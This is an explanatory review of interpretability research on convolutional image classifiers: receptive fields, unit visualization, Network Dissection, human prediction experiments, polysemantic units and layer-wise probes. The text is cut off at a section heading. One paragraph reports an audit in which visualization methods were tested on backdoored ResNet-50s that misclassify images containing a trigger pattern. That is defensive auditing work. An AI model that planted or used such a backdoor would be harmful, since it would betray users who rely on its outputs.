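# What is still unknown about how convolutional image classifiers process images and which features decide their labels

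## What is a convolutional image classifier, and what would count as understanding one?

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. It slides small filters across the image, then slides more filters across the results, repeating this process through anywhere from eight layers to more than a hundred. Engineers choose the number and size of the filters. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside them, called weights, over many labelled photographs so that the network gives the correct label a higher probability. Training does not specify which properties of a photograph the network should use, and researchers still disagree about which ones it does use.

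Transformers, a newer design in which every patch of an image can interact with every other, have replaced convolutional networks in much of large-scale computer vision. In 2026, convolutional classifiers are still common where a model has to be small, fast or cheap, for instance in phones, cameras, production lines and medical imaging.

Most research on the inner workings of convolutional classifiers concerns networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs labeled by paid online workers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that made a subset of ImageNet the standard test. The subset has 1,000 categories, none of which contains another. Each photograph has exactly one label, however many objects it shows, so naming another object in the photograph can count as an error. Partly for that reason,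 researchers use two error rates. Top-1 error is the share of images whose highest-scoring label is wrong, and top-5 error is the share whose correct label is not among the five highest-scoring labels.

Five networks come up often. AlexNet had eight layers with weights and won the 2012 contest with a top-5 error of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). The VGG networks were built almost entirely from small 3×3 filters and reached 16 and 19 layers (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*). InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, has 22 layers (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014, *Going Deeper with Convolutions*). Its modules run filters of several sizes side by side and merge the results (*A Non-Technical Survey on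 Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, 2018). ResNet added shortcuts around groups of layers and reached 152 layers (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*). ConvNeXt is a ResNet rebuilt step by step to resemble a transformer while remaining purely convolutional, and it reached 87.8 percent top-1 accuracy (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022, *A ConvNet for the 2020s*).

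### From pixels to a label in ResNet-50

The 50-layer ResNet is a convenient one to follow. A photograph enters as three grids of 224×224 numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and the first layer applies 64 filters to them. Each filter is a block of weights 7 pixels wide, 7 high and three colours deep, which makes 147 weights. At every position the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products:

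$$z_c(i,j) = b_c + \sum_{k}\sum_{u,v} w_{c,k}(u,v)\; x_k(si+u,\; sj+v)$$

Here x_k is input channel k (in the first layer, a colour), w_{c,k} is the slice of filter c that applies to that channel, and b_c is a constant, also learned in training. The stride s is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. The filter uses the same weights at every position, so if it responds to a vertical edge in one corner of the image, it responds to the same edge in the other corners too. Its responses across the image form a map, and a filter together with its map is called a unit, or channel.

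After each convolution, the network rescales the maps (batch normalization). In most places it then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear step like ReLU, any stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

The maps also shrink. The first layer's filters move two pixels at a time, so its maps measure 112×112. A max-pooling layer then keeps the largest value in each 3×3 window, also moving in steps of two, which reduces the maps to 56×56. At three later points, a layer that moves in steps of two halves the width and height, down to 7×7, while the number of channels grows to 2,048.

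Between the pooling layer and the output stand 16 residual blocks. In each, a 1×1 convolution cuts the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution works on the reduced set, and a second 1×1 convolution brings the number back up. The block then adds its own input to what these three layers have computed:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

A block adds an update to its input x, then applies a ReLU to the sum. The shortcut carries x to the addition, or a linear projection of x if the block changes the size of the maps. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the shortcut to solve a training problem. A 34-layer network without it had a higher top-1 error than an 18-layer one (28.54 against 27.94 percent), while with it the deeper network had the lower error (25.03 against 27.88 percent). The shortcut also lets a block change the description of the image it receives only slightly, or hardly at all, instead of building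 a new one.

After the last block, global average pooling replaces each 7×7 map by its mean. That leaves 2,048 numbers and discards the record of where on the grid each response occurred. For each of the 1,000 classes the final layer forms a weighted sum of these numbers, the class score or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{m} e^{z_m}}$$

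Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the label is the class with the highest score. The 50 layers counted in ResNet-50's name are the first convolution, three convolutions in each of the 16 blocks, and the final layer. One pass through the network takes about 3.8 billion multiplications and additions.

### How much of the image can affect a unit

The receptive field of a unit at a given position is the region of the input image that can affect it there. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width from the filter width k and stride s of every layer on the way. Taken one layer at a time, their formula amounts to

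$$R_l = R_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = 1$$

so each layer widens the field by its filter width minus one, times the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions on its input map.

Suppose a network applies a 3×3 convolution with stride 1, a 2×2 pooling layer with stride 2, and another 3×3 convolution. After the first convolution, the receptive field is 1 + 2×1 = 3 input pixels wide. Pooling widens it to 3 + 1×1 = 4. Neighbouring positions are now two pixels apart, so the second convolution widens it to 4 + 2×2 = 8. Without the pooling layer, the two convolutions would cover only 5 pixels.

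The same sum for ResNet-50 runs as follows.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Map size | Channels | Blocks | Receptive field at its end (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112×112 | 64 | – | 7 |
| Max pooling | 56×56 | 64 | – | 11 |
| Stage 1 | 56×56 | 256 | 3 | 35 |
| Stage 2 | 28×28 | 512 | 4 | 99 |
| Stage 3 | 14×14 | 1,024 | 6 | 291 |
| Stage 4 | 7×7 | 2,048 | 3 | 483 |

The last number matches the one Araujo and colleagues published. It is more than twice the width of the photograph, so every unit at the end of ResNet-50 can in principle respond to the whole picture.

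Pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the unit much more than pixels at the edge, because they reach it by more paths. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve and that the region with substantial influence fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. The figures in the table are therefore upper limits on the size of that region.

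Araujo and colleagues also found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of receptive field size across about a dozen networks. They conjecture that a large field is necessary but not sufficient for high accuracy. The networks also differed in depth, width and many other ways, so the correlation cannot establish whether a large field is necessary, and they call for experiments that vary filter sizes and strides.

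### The textbook account, and two meanings of "stage"

Widening receptive fields suggest that early layers respond to edges, the next ones to textures, later ones to parts of objects, and the last to whole objects. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a teaching tool, presents a version of this progression, from edges to car headlights, as background knowledge. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (Hadji and Wildes, 2018), by contrast, describes the progression from edges to parts to objects as a view people advocate, and lists what exactly the filters have learned as an open question.

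The account is best treated as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes largely from studies of single units. The sizes of units' receptive fields support only a weak form of it. A unit whose field is 11 pixels wide cannot respond to a whole dog that fills the frame, so only units in later layers, which have wider fields, can respond to objects that large. A unit whose field spans the picture can respond to the dog's overall shape, but it may respond only to a patch of fur.

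The word "stage" can cause a related confusion. An architectural stage is a run of layers that work at the same spatial resolution. ResNet-50's designers gave it four, for reasons that had only partly to do with recognizing things. Liu and colleagues call ResNet's division of computation among its stages "largely empirical" and say the 14×14 stage is long because object detectors attach to maps of that size. When they changed the number of blocks per stage from (3, 4, 6, 3) to (3, 3, 9, 3), top-1 accuracy rose from 78.8 to 79.4 percent, and they expect that a better split exists.

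A functional stage is a run of layers that does one distinct job in the computation. Determining whether a trained network has any functional stages takes evidence about what its layers do, which a diagram of the architecture cannot provide. ResNet-50 has four architectural stages and the textbook account has four steps, but nothing in the design assigns textures to the second stage or parts to the third.

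### Why the weights do not settle it

Anyone can download a trained ResNet-50 and inspect every number in it. The weights, together with the architecture, determine exactly what the network computes for any photograph, but they don't specify which properties of photographs the intermediate results correspond to.

The first layer's filters are fairly easy to interpret because they act directly on colours and can be printed as small pictures. A filter in the thirtieth layer acts on hundreds of channels, and its weights can be interpreted only by someone who already knows what those channels respond to. That depends on all the earlier layers and on the photographs the network receives. We might establish that the "dog" score rises with a certain channel, but whether that channel responds to fur, carpet, or the lawns on which people photograph dogs depends on both the weights and the world's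 photographs.

ReLU makes the network harder to understand. For any one photograph, each ReLU either passes its value or blocks it, and each pooling window selects one position. With those choices fixed, the score for a class is a weighted sum of pixels. A different photograph leads to different choices and a different sum, so no single list of pixel weights describes the network. Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem among students. Based on interviews with instructors and a survey of former students, they identified connecting single operations to the behaviour of the whole network as a main obstacle to learning.

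Networks with different weights can all be called "ResNet-50". Liu and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 78.8 percent just by training it with a newer recipe. Two networks with the same architecture may well use different features, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

Researchers therefore run experiments on trained networks. For a linear probe, they freeze the network and record one layer's activations on a set of images. They then train a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum per answer, to predict some property of the image from those activations, and measure its accuracy on new images. If accuracy is high, a weighted sum is enough to recover the property from the layer. Simonyan and Zisserman used a similar method to classify images in other data sets. They trained a linear classifier on VGG's features, without retraining VGG, and got excellent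 results. A successful probe doesn't show whether any later layer uses the property. If a probe fails, the layer may still contain the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

Ablation tests more directly whether a network uses a particular part. The experimenter removes or disables the part, for example by setting one unit's map to zero or to its average value, and compares the outputs before and after. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported an early result for whole layers: removing any convolutional layer made AlexNet worse, although each held no more than 1 percent of its parameters. This shows that the removed part contributed something, but not what it contributed. Unless the network is retrained, later layers also receive inputs unlike any they met in training, which may cause some of the damage. Retraining avoids this problem, but then the experiment tests whether a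 network can do without the part rather than whether the original network used it.

### Four ways a feature can matter

In this literature, "feature" can mean either a property of the image, such as fur, or the network's internal signal that represents that property. Even in the first sense, saying that a network "uses fur" to recognize dogs can mean four different things.

Saying that fur matters to a classifier can mean four different things. Fur is readable if a probe can detect it from some layer. It wins in a conflict if the network picks the class that fur suggests when another cue suggests a different class. It is necessary if removing it from the image changes the label, and sufficient if the label stays the same when everything else is removed. Each claim needs its own experiment, because any one can be true of a network without the others being true.

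A feature can be sufficient for a label without being necessary. Suppose a classifier outputs "dog" whenever it finds fur or a snout, and "no dog" otherwise. If a photograph contains both, painting out only the snout leaves the output unchanged because the fur is still there, and removing only the fur leaves it unchanged because of the snout. An experimenter who removed one cue at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered, even though they are the only two cues the classifier uses.

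Whether a cue is necessary also varies from picture to picture. A photograph of a dog from behind shows no snout, so the fur is necessary. Suppose that 80 of 100 dog photographs show both cues, 10 show only fur and 10 show only a snout. Removing the fur from all of them would make the classifier mislabel 10, and removing the snouts in a separate test would make it mislabel another 10. Removing both cues would make it mislabel all 100. Many studies measure reliance on a feature by how much accuracy drops when it is removed. Here, the two single-cue tests would account for 20 labels and miss the other 80. If the classifier's rule required both cues instead of either one, removing either cue from a picture with both would change the output, though neither cue would be sufficient alone.

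The same toy classifier can illustrate the other two claims. Suppose one of its layers also detects whether the dog wears a collar, but the final step ignores that signal. A probe could then detect collars perfectly, even though they never affect the label. Now suppose the classifier also has a class "bird", which it assigns whenever it detects feathers, even if it also detects fur. It would label a composite picture with both as "bird". This result correctly shows that feathers override fur, but it doesn't explain how the classifier labels ordinary photographs of dogs, which contain no feathers.

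Many cues occur together in real photographs, so a network can easily learn rules of the fur-or-snout type during training. AlexNet's training encouraged such rules through dropout, which randomly set each unit's output in two of the layers to zero with probability one half, with a new random choice for every training image. Krizhevsky and colleagues explain that a unit then cannot rely on the presence of particular other units. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their ResNets without dropout, so only experiments can show how much redundancy those networks contain.

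## How do we know what a single unit responds to?

The evidence for the textbook progression from edges to objects comes mostly from studies of single units. In these studies, researchers need to turn a unit's activity into something a person can look at or name. Hadji and Wildes divide the visual methods for doing this into two families. Dataset-centric methods run many photographs through the network and find the ones that activate a unit most, while network-centric methods produce a new image from the network's weights alone.

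### Deconvolution images

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, gave an early layer-by-layer description of an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet. They ran ImageNet's validation photographs through it and kept the nine strongest responses for each unit they examined. To trace each response back to pixels, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse. Max pooling has no exact reverse because it keeps only the largest value in each window, so they recorded the position of each largest value during the forward pass. In the reverse pass, they put values back in those positions, applied a ReLU, and applied the layer's filters flipped vertically and horizontally. Repeating these steps down to the input gives an image of the structure that excited the unit.

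In layer 2, Zeiler and Fergus found corners and combinations of edges with colours, and in layer 3 they found textures such as mesh patterns. Layer 4 had units for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had units for whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. One layer-5 unit fits this progression badly because it responded to grass in the background. Its nine image patches seemed to have little in common until the deconvolution images showed the grass.

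Some of the clarity of these images comes from the photographs used to make them. The positions recorded by the max-pooling layers differ from photograph to photograph, and Zeiler and Fergus point out that each image therefore resembles a small piece of the original photograph. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method does not always work well without max-pooling layers. In the higher layers of the network tested, it failed to produce sharp, recognizable structure.

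To check their deconvolution images, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across three photographs. A unit's activity fell strongly when the square covered the region shown in its deconvolution image, so the image showed the right region. But in a photograph of a car, the most active layer-5 unit responded to lettering on the car, while the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. So even a correct description of the most active unit may not identify what decides the label.

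### Feature visualization

Feature visualization needs no photographs. The algorithm starts from an image of random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would change the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats. In its general form, it searches for the image

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\left[\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} a_c(i,j;x) \;-\; \lambda R(x)\right]$$

where a_c(i,j;x) is the activation of unit c at position (i,j) of its H×W map. The first term is the unit's average response. R(x) penalizes images with unwanted properties, such as a lot of noise, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009, and most later tests use a 2017 version by Chris Olah and colleagues.

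The penalty is one form of regularization. Another is to shift and rotate the image slightly at random during the search, which favours patterns that still excite the unit when they move a little. Without regularization, the search tends to produce a noisy pattern that excites the unit strongly but contains nothing a person can recognize. Regularized images often show recognizable things such as eyes or dogs' faces, but they also depend on what engineers think an image should look like.

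Supporters argue that synthetic images show more clearly than photographs which feature excites a unit. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two the unit responds to. An image built from noise need only contain the feature that excites the unit. Zeiler and Fergus objected that a single optimal image does not show how much an input can vary and still excite the unit. The 2017 version eases this problem by generating several different images.

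### Network Dissection

A person still has to decide what all these pictures show, which Hadji and Wildes call a major limitation. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced that judgement with a measurement. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel.

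For each unit k, they find the threshold T_k that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the collection. They enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image and mark the region M_k(x) where it reaches the threshold. They then compare this region with L_c(x), the pixels that carry the label for concept c, and add up the results over the images x:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

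This score, intersection over union, is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is labeled with the highest-scoring one.

The threshold is low in absolute terms, since two regions of 1,000 pixels each need to share only 77 to meet it. It is still well above chance, because two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5 percent of the pixels would score about 0.0025. A fixed threshold also works against common concepts. A unit that is active at 0.5 percent of positions cannot meet it for a colour that covers more than an eighth of all pixels, even if the unit responds only to that colour.

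*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports counts for the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, instead of ImageNet's objects. Human raters looked at the image patches that activated each unit most and wrote short descriptions. The table counts the units whose descriptions raters then confirmed, and its last row gives the share of those units for which raters also accepted Network Dissection's automatic label.

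| Type of description | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
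| Automatic label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The counts fit a gradual shift better than a sequence of steps. Most interpretable units in layer 1 are colour units, but by layer 5 few are, and most are object units. Object units are already the largest group in layer 3, though, and texture units are most numerous in layer 4. Part units first appear in layer 3, two layers after the first object units, although the textbook account says they should come before object units. No layer has more than 17 part units.

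A unit labelled with an object may also be responding to only a part of that object, or to its texture or colour. A unit in AlexNet's third layer has a receptive field 99 pixels wide, less than half the width of the photograph. If its label is "car", its strongest responses fell on cars, but they may depend on a wheel or a patch of shiny metal. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network to recognize scenes, a unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. The label changed for 117 units, and for 96 of these the old and new concepts had a similar shape, texture or colour. The dog unit may have been responding to white texture all along, which would be consistent with its label, but retraining also changed the weights, so this result doesn't prove it.

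The mix of units also depends on training. The scene network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors when Bau and colleagues trained it without dropout. Networks trained on ImageNet had fewer distinct detectors than networks trained on scenes, so the table may overstate how many object units an ImageNet classifier contains.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are the right thing to inspect. They rotated layer 5, replacing its 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them. Later layers could undo this rotation exactly, so no information was lost, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the layers above and got nearly the same accuracy with the rotated units (51.7 percent) as with the originals (51.9 percent). Training had thus aligned many units with concepts people can name, although the network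 did not need this alignment to classify well.

A unit can score poorly only because its concept is missing from Broden. Labels can also be ambiguous. For example, raters described one unit as "windows", while the algorithm labelled it "chequered". *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) adds that Network Dissection conflates how well a unit matches a labelled concept with how easily people can interpret it.

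### Can people predict a unit from its pictures?

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1 with 10 participants in one experiment and 23 in another. In each trial, a participant looked at reference images for one unit and chose which of two new photographs excited it strongly. One photograph came from those that excited the unit most and the other from those that excited it least, which made the task as easy as possible.

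In the first experiment, participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic reference images, where guessing would give 50 percent. With photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they chose correctly 92 percent of the time and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. In the second experiment, experts and laypeople did not differ significantly. With a single reference image instead of a full set, accuracy fell to 73 percent for photographs and about 65 percent for synthetic images.

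Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because the purpose of an explanation is to show how units behave on natural images. That seems fair for a study of image classifiers, but this test doesn't settle whether synthetic images are better at separating the causes of a unit's response, which their supporters consider their main strength.

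Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that claim with 323 online participants and two experts, the study's first authors. They took a photograph that strongly excited an InceptionV1 unit and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covered. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the unit's activation most, and in the other, where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more.

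Without reference images, participants were right 60 percent of the time. Synthetic images raised this to about 67 percent, and photographs and other reference images raised it to 66 or 67 percent. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have given 63 percent. The two experts did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores. A fixed square cannot isolate a feature of any other size or shape, which limits how well anyone could do. Still, synthetic images had no measurable advantage over the other reference images on the kind of task that should suit them best.

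*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested larger and more accurate networks than InceptionV1 and found none that was easier to interpret. It repeated the first task with more than 1,900 participants and 767 units from nine networks, including ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and two vision transformers. Scores were around 80 percent for every network when the references were photographs, and lower when they were synthetic images. ConvNeXt and the transformers were harder to interpret than InceptionV1. In most of the networks, a unit's depth was only weakly related to how easy it was to interpret.

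### Strong responses and ordinary ones

All these methods describe a unit by its strongest responses. To test how far such descriptions extend, Zimmermann and colleagues made their 2023 task harder for units in two versions of ResNet-50. They replaced the photographs that excited a unit most with photographs at the 99th percentile of its activations, which still excite the unit more than 99 percent of photographs do. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell nearly to chance. With photographs as references, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The activations formed a single smooth distribution with no separate peak at the top, so there was no sign that the strongest responses were of a distinct kind.

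Ordinary responses matter because later layers receive whatever value a unit produces. Suppose a unit produces 10 for dog faces and 3 for carpets, and its weight in the "dog" score is 0.5. A carpet then adds 1.5 to the "dog" score even when the photograph contains no dog. The nine photographs that produce the unit's strongest responses might all show dog faces, so someone who looked only at those would miss its response to carpets.

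Suppose someone knows a function's highest and lowest values and which inputs produce them. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove in *Don't trust your eyes* that, for most kinds of function, including neural networks, this knowledge cannot guarantee a correct prediction of whether another input's value is closer to the highest or the lowest. A guarantee requires strong extra knowledge, for example that the function changes very slowly. The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks might behave better.

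Geirhos and colleagues made synthetic images to activate units in the last layer of a trained InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one class. They then compared how these images and photographs activated every earlier layer. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a synthetic "cat" image were about as different from those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of other classes were. Similarity rose only in the last third. Synthetic images may therefore activate a unit through a different path than photographs do. The experiment covered only last-layer units, so it does not show whether the same is true for units in the middle of the network.

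### Do the pictures reveal an abnormal network?

Visualizations have been proposed as a way to find hidden faults in networks. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested five visualization methods on 24 deliberately abnormal ResNet-50s and 12 normal ones that differed from each other only in their random seeds. Four of the methods were heat maps. The fifth, Caricatures, is a form of feature visualization that synthesizes an image to match a layer's activations for a given photograph. Software measured how much each network's images differed from those of the normal networks, averaged over 50 photographs. A method counted as detecting an abnormal network if this difference was larger than for any normal one.

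Caricatures detected all 10 networks with stark abnormalities, such as training on very noisy images, and all six networks with a backdoor, a trigger pattern that causes errors on any image containing it. But it detected only one of four networks trained on photographs with the class number printed in a corner. It missed the network trained on images with blurred faces and all three networks trained without photographs of one class.

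Some of these failures are unsurprising, because with 1,000 classes, a random sample of 50 photographs has only about a one-in-twenty chance of including the missing class. But Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the visualizations could identify the photographs on which a network behaved abnormally. For the missing classes, the results for Caricatures varied around chance. Normal-looking images would therefore give an auditor little reason to conclude that the network was normal.

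### The defenders' reply

Chris Olah and colleagues, who defend feature visualization, wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". They recommend combining it with photographs and other methods. Geirhos and colleagues accept feature visualization for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis.

On this view, researchers use a picture to guess what a unit might do, then test the guess by studying the same network at length. Participants in the 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues took about four to nine seconds per trial, so we can learn little from their scores about what weeks of work on one unit could achieve. Researchers used visualizations to write, by hand, a working replacement for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Visualizations also helped Zeiler and Fergus notice flaws in AlexNet's first two layers. They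 changed the size and stride of the first filters and got a more accurate network.

Critics have also suspected that published pictures show unusually clear units. Borowski and colleagues found little sign of this, since participants did not do significantly better on hand-picked units than on random ones. Borowski and colleagues also cite work by Ari Morcos and colleagues that raises a harder problem, because it suggests that easily understandable units play a smaller role in the network than others.

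### Units that respond to several things

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. Bau and colleagues show one GoogLeNet unit that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. These examples also show why it is hard to establish that a unit is polysemantic. Horses and dogs both have fur and four legs, and many jets have white, rounded bodies, so each unit may respond to a single visual property that has no short name in English.

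The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports that, in an automated version of the human prediction task, differences between networks came mainly from a small group of very uninterpretable units, and links that group to superposition.

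A polysemantic unit can easily mislead someone who looks only at the images that excite it most. If horses excite the unit slightly more than dogs do, the top nine photographs may all show horses. Network Dissection also hides the unit's other responses, because it keeps only the highest-scoring label.

Two recent methods look for the separate components inside one unit. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scores how polysemantic each channel of a ResNet-50 is, then uses image patches to test whether the components it finds affect the channel's response. *DUNE* (2026) splits the unit itself. It takes cases in which the unit is active, measures how much each channel in the previous layer contributed, and groups cases with similar contributions. It then replaces the unit's weights w with K sets of weights that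 add up to the original:

$$w = w^{(1)} + w^{(2)} + \cdots + w^{(K)}$$

Each set defines a subunit, and the subunits' activations add up to the original activation, so the network still computes the same thing. A unit that responds to both horses and dogs might become two subunits, one for each animal. This can work only if the two animals activate the unit through different channels in the previous layer.

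Other researchers no longer treat the individual neuron as the basic element. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts any single number computed from the input as a unit, including a weighted combination of channels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a general shift from individual neurons to features that may be spread across many neurons. Researchers now often use sparse autoencoders to look for such features. One reason for the shift, according to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), is that individual neurons are not privileged directions for describing a layer.

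The rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues suggests the opposite, at least for AlexNet, where single units matched named concepts far more often than random mixtures of units did. But random mixtures are a weak comparison, because an algorithm that searches for meaningful combinations of units could find better descriptions than either, even in a layer where many single units are easy to name.

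## Do the layers form distinct stages?

Studies of single units describe a network a few channels at a time. Researchers can also record all of a layer's activations together and measure how they change from one layer to the next. If a network has functional stages, the activations should change little within a stage and a lot at the boundary between two stages.

### What probes find at each depth

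Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear probe on each layer's activations. For layer k, with activations h_k, the probe computes

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_k h_k + b_k)$$

and predicts the same classes as the network itself. Fitting W_k and b_k is a convex problem, which means that training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

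Researchers asked whether the blocks of a ResNet gradually refine a single description of the image or replace it with a new one at some point. They put a probe after each of the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. An early block outputs about 800,000 numbers, too many for a practical probe, so they first averaged each channel over all positions. A probe on the raw input was wrong 99 percent of the time.

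| Architectural stage | Probe error after each block (percent) |
|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 94, 89, 88 |
| Stage 2 | 87, 82, 79, 76 |
| Stage 3 | 77, 69, 67, 62, 57, 51 |
| Stage 4 | 41, 39, 31 |

The error falls at almost every block. It barely changes across two of the three boundaries between architectural stages (88 to 87 percent and 76 to 77 percent). At the third it drops by 10 points, the largest drop between neighbouring blocks, but drops of 8 points also occur inside stages 3 and 4. This pattern looks more like steady refinement than a sequence of separate jobs.

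The averaging probably makes the early layers look worse than they are. The probe receives an edge unit's mean response, which reflects how much edge the photograph contains but not where the edges are. The network's later layers do receive the edges' locations.

Alain and Bengio found the regularity surprising, because training puts direct pressure only on the last layer to make the classes separable. Separability in earlier layers is a by-product. It also cannot come from new information. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

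$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No layer can therefore know more about the photograph than the layer before it. Rising probe accuracy means that the class becomes easier to read, while the total amount of information stays the same or shrinks.

Some of the improvement doesn't require training. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio measured a probe error of 8 percent at the input and 2 percent after layers whose weights were still random. The largest gain came at the first ReLU. A good probe score is therefore evidence of learning only if it beats the score from an untrained copy of the network.

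The depth at which accuracy levels off also depends on what the probe has to predict. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a 2025 study of ResNet-152, probes for 300 classes reached their highest accuracy only at the end of the network, while the accuracy of probes that separated animals from objects levelled off around layer 124. Judging only by the animal-object probes, the last 27 or so layers would seem to do nothing useful.

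An average over many images can also hide abrupt changes. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock and colleagues (2021) tracked the decision for each image separately. At each layer, they found the training images with the most similar activations and took the most common class among them. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer where this class matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it in every later layer. By this measure, the network effectively classifies easy images after a few layers and difficult ones after more.

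The smooth ResNet-50 results count against one large step at the same depth for all images, but they are compatible with a sharp step at a depth that varies between images. If a tenth of all images reached their prediction depth at each of ten layers, average accuracy would rise in a straight line even though every image switched abruptly.

### How much of its input a layer passes on

Class probes measure one kind of progress. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured loss instead, by testing how well a decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output. For each layer, they took one patch the size of its filters from each of 40,000 images, fitted a linear decoder, and tested it on patches from 8,000 other images. Their score is

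$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(X,\hat X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

where X is the patch and X̂ its reconstruction. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means that the decoder does no better than always guessing the average patch.

They probed nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In seven of them, counting only layers with filters larger than 1×1, the score started near 1.0 and ended between 0.1 and 0.4. The decline was uneven. Four 3×3 convolutions of the same size in the second architectural stage of ResNet-50 scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38.

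Compression predicted the score best. It is the number of directions in which a layer's input patches vary appreciably, divided by the number of channels in its output. The layer that scored 0.85 had a ratio of 3.5, and the other three had ratios between 6.8 and 7.6. In ResNet-50, depth had no significant correlation with the score. Spiridonov and colleagues also replaced each trained layer with a random one that received the same input. This changed the average score in ResNet-50 by only 0.003, and they found no effect of training common to all the networks.

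These scores are lower limits, because stronger decoders recovered more from the layers that compress most. Even so, they don't show a depth at which convolutional networks in general switch from keeping information to discarding it.

### Blocks of similar layers

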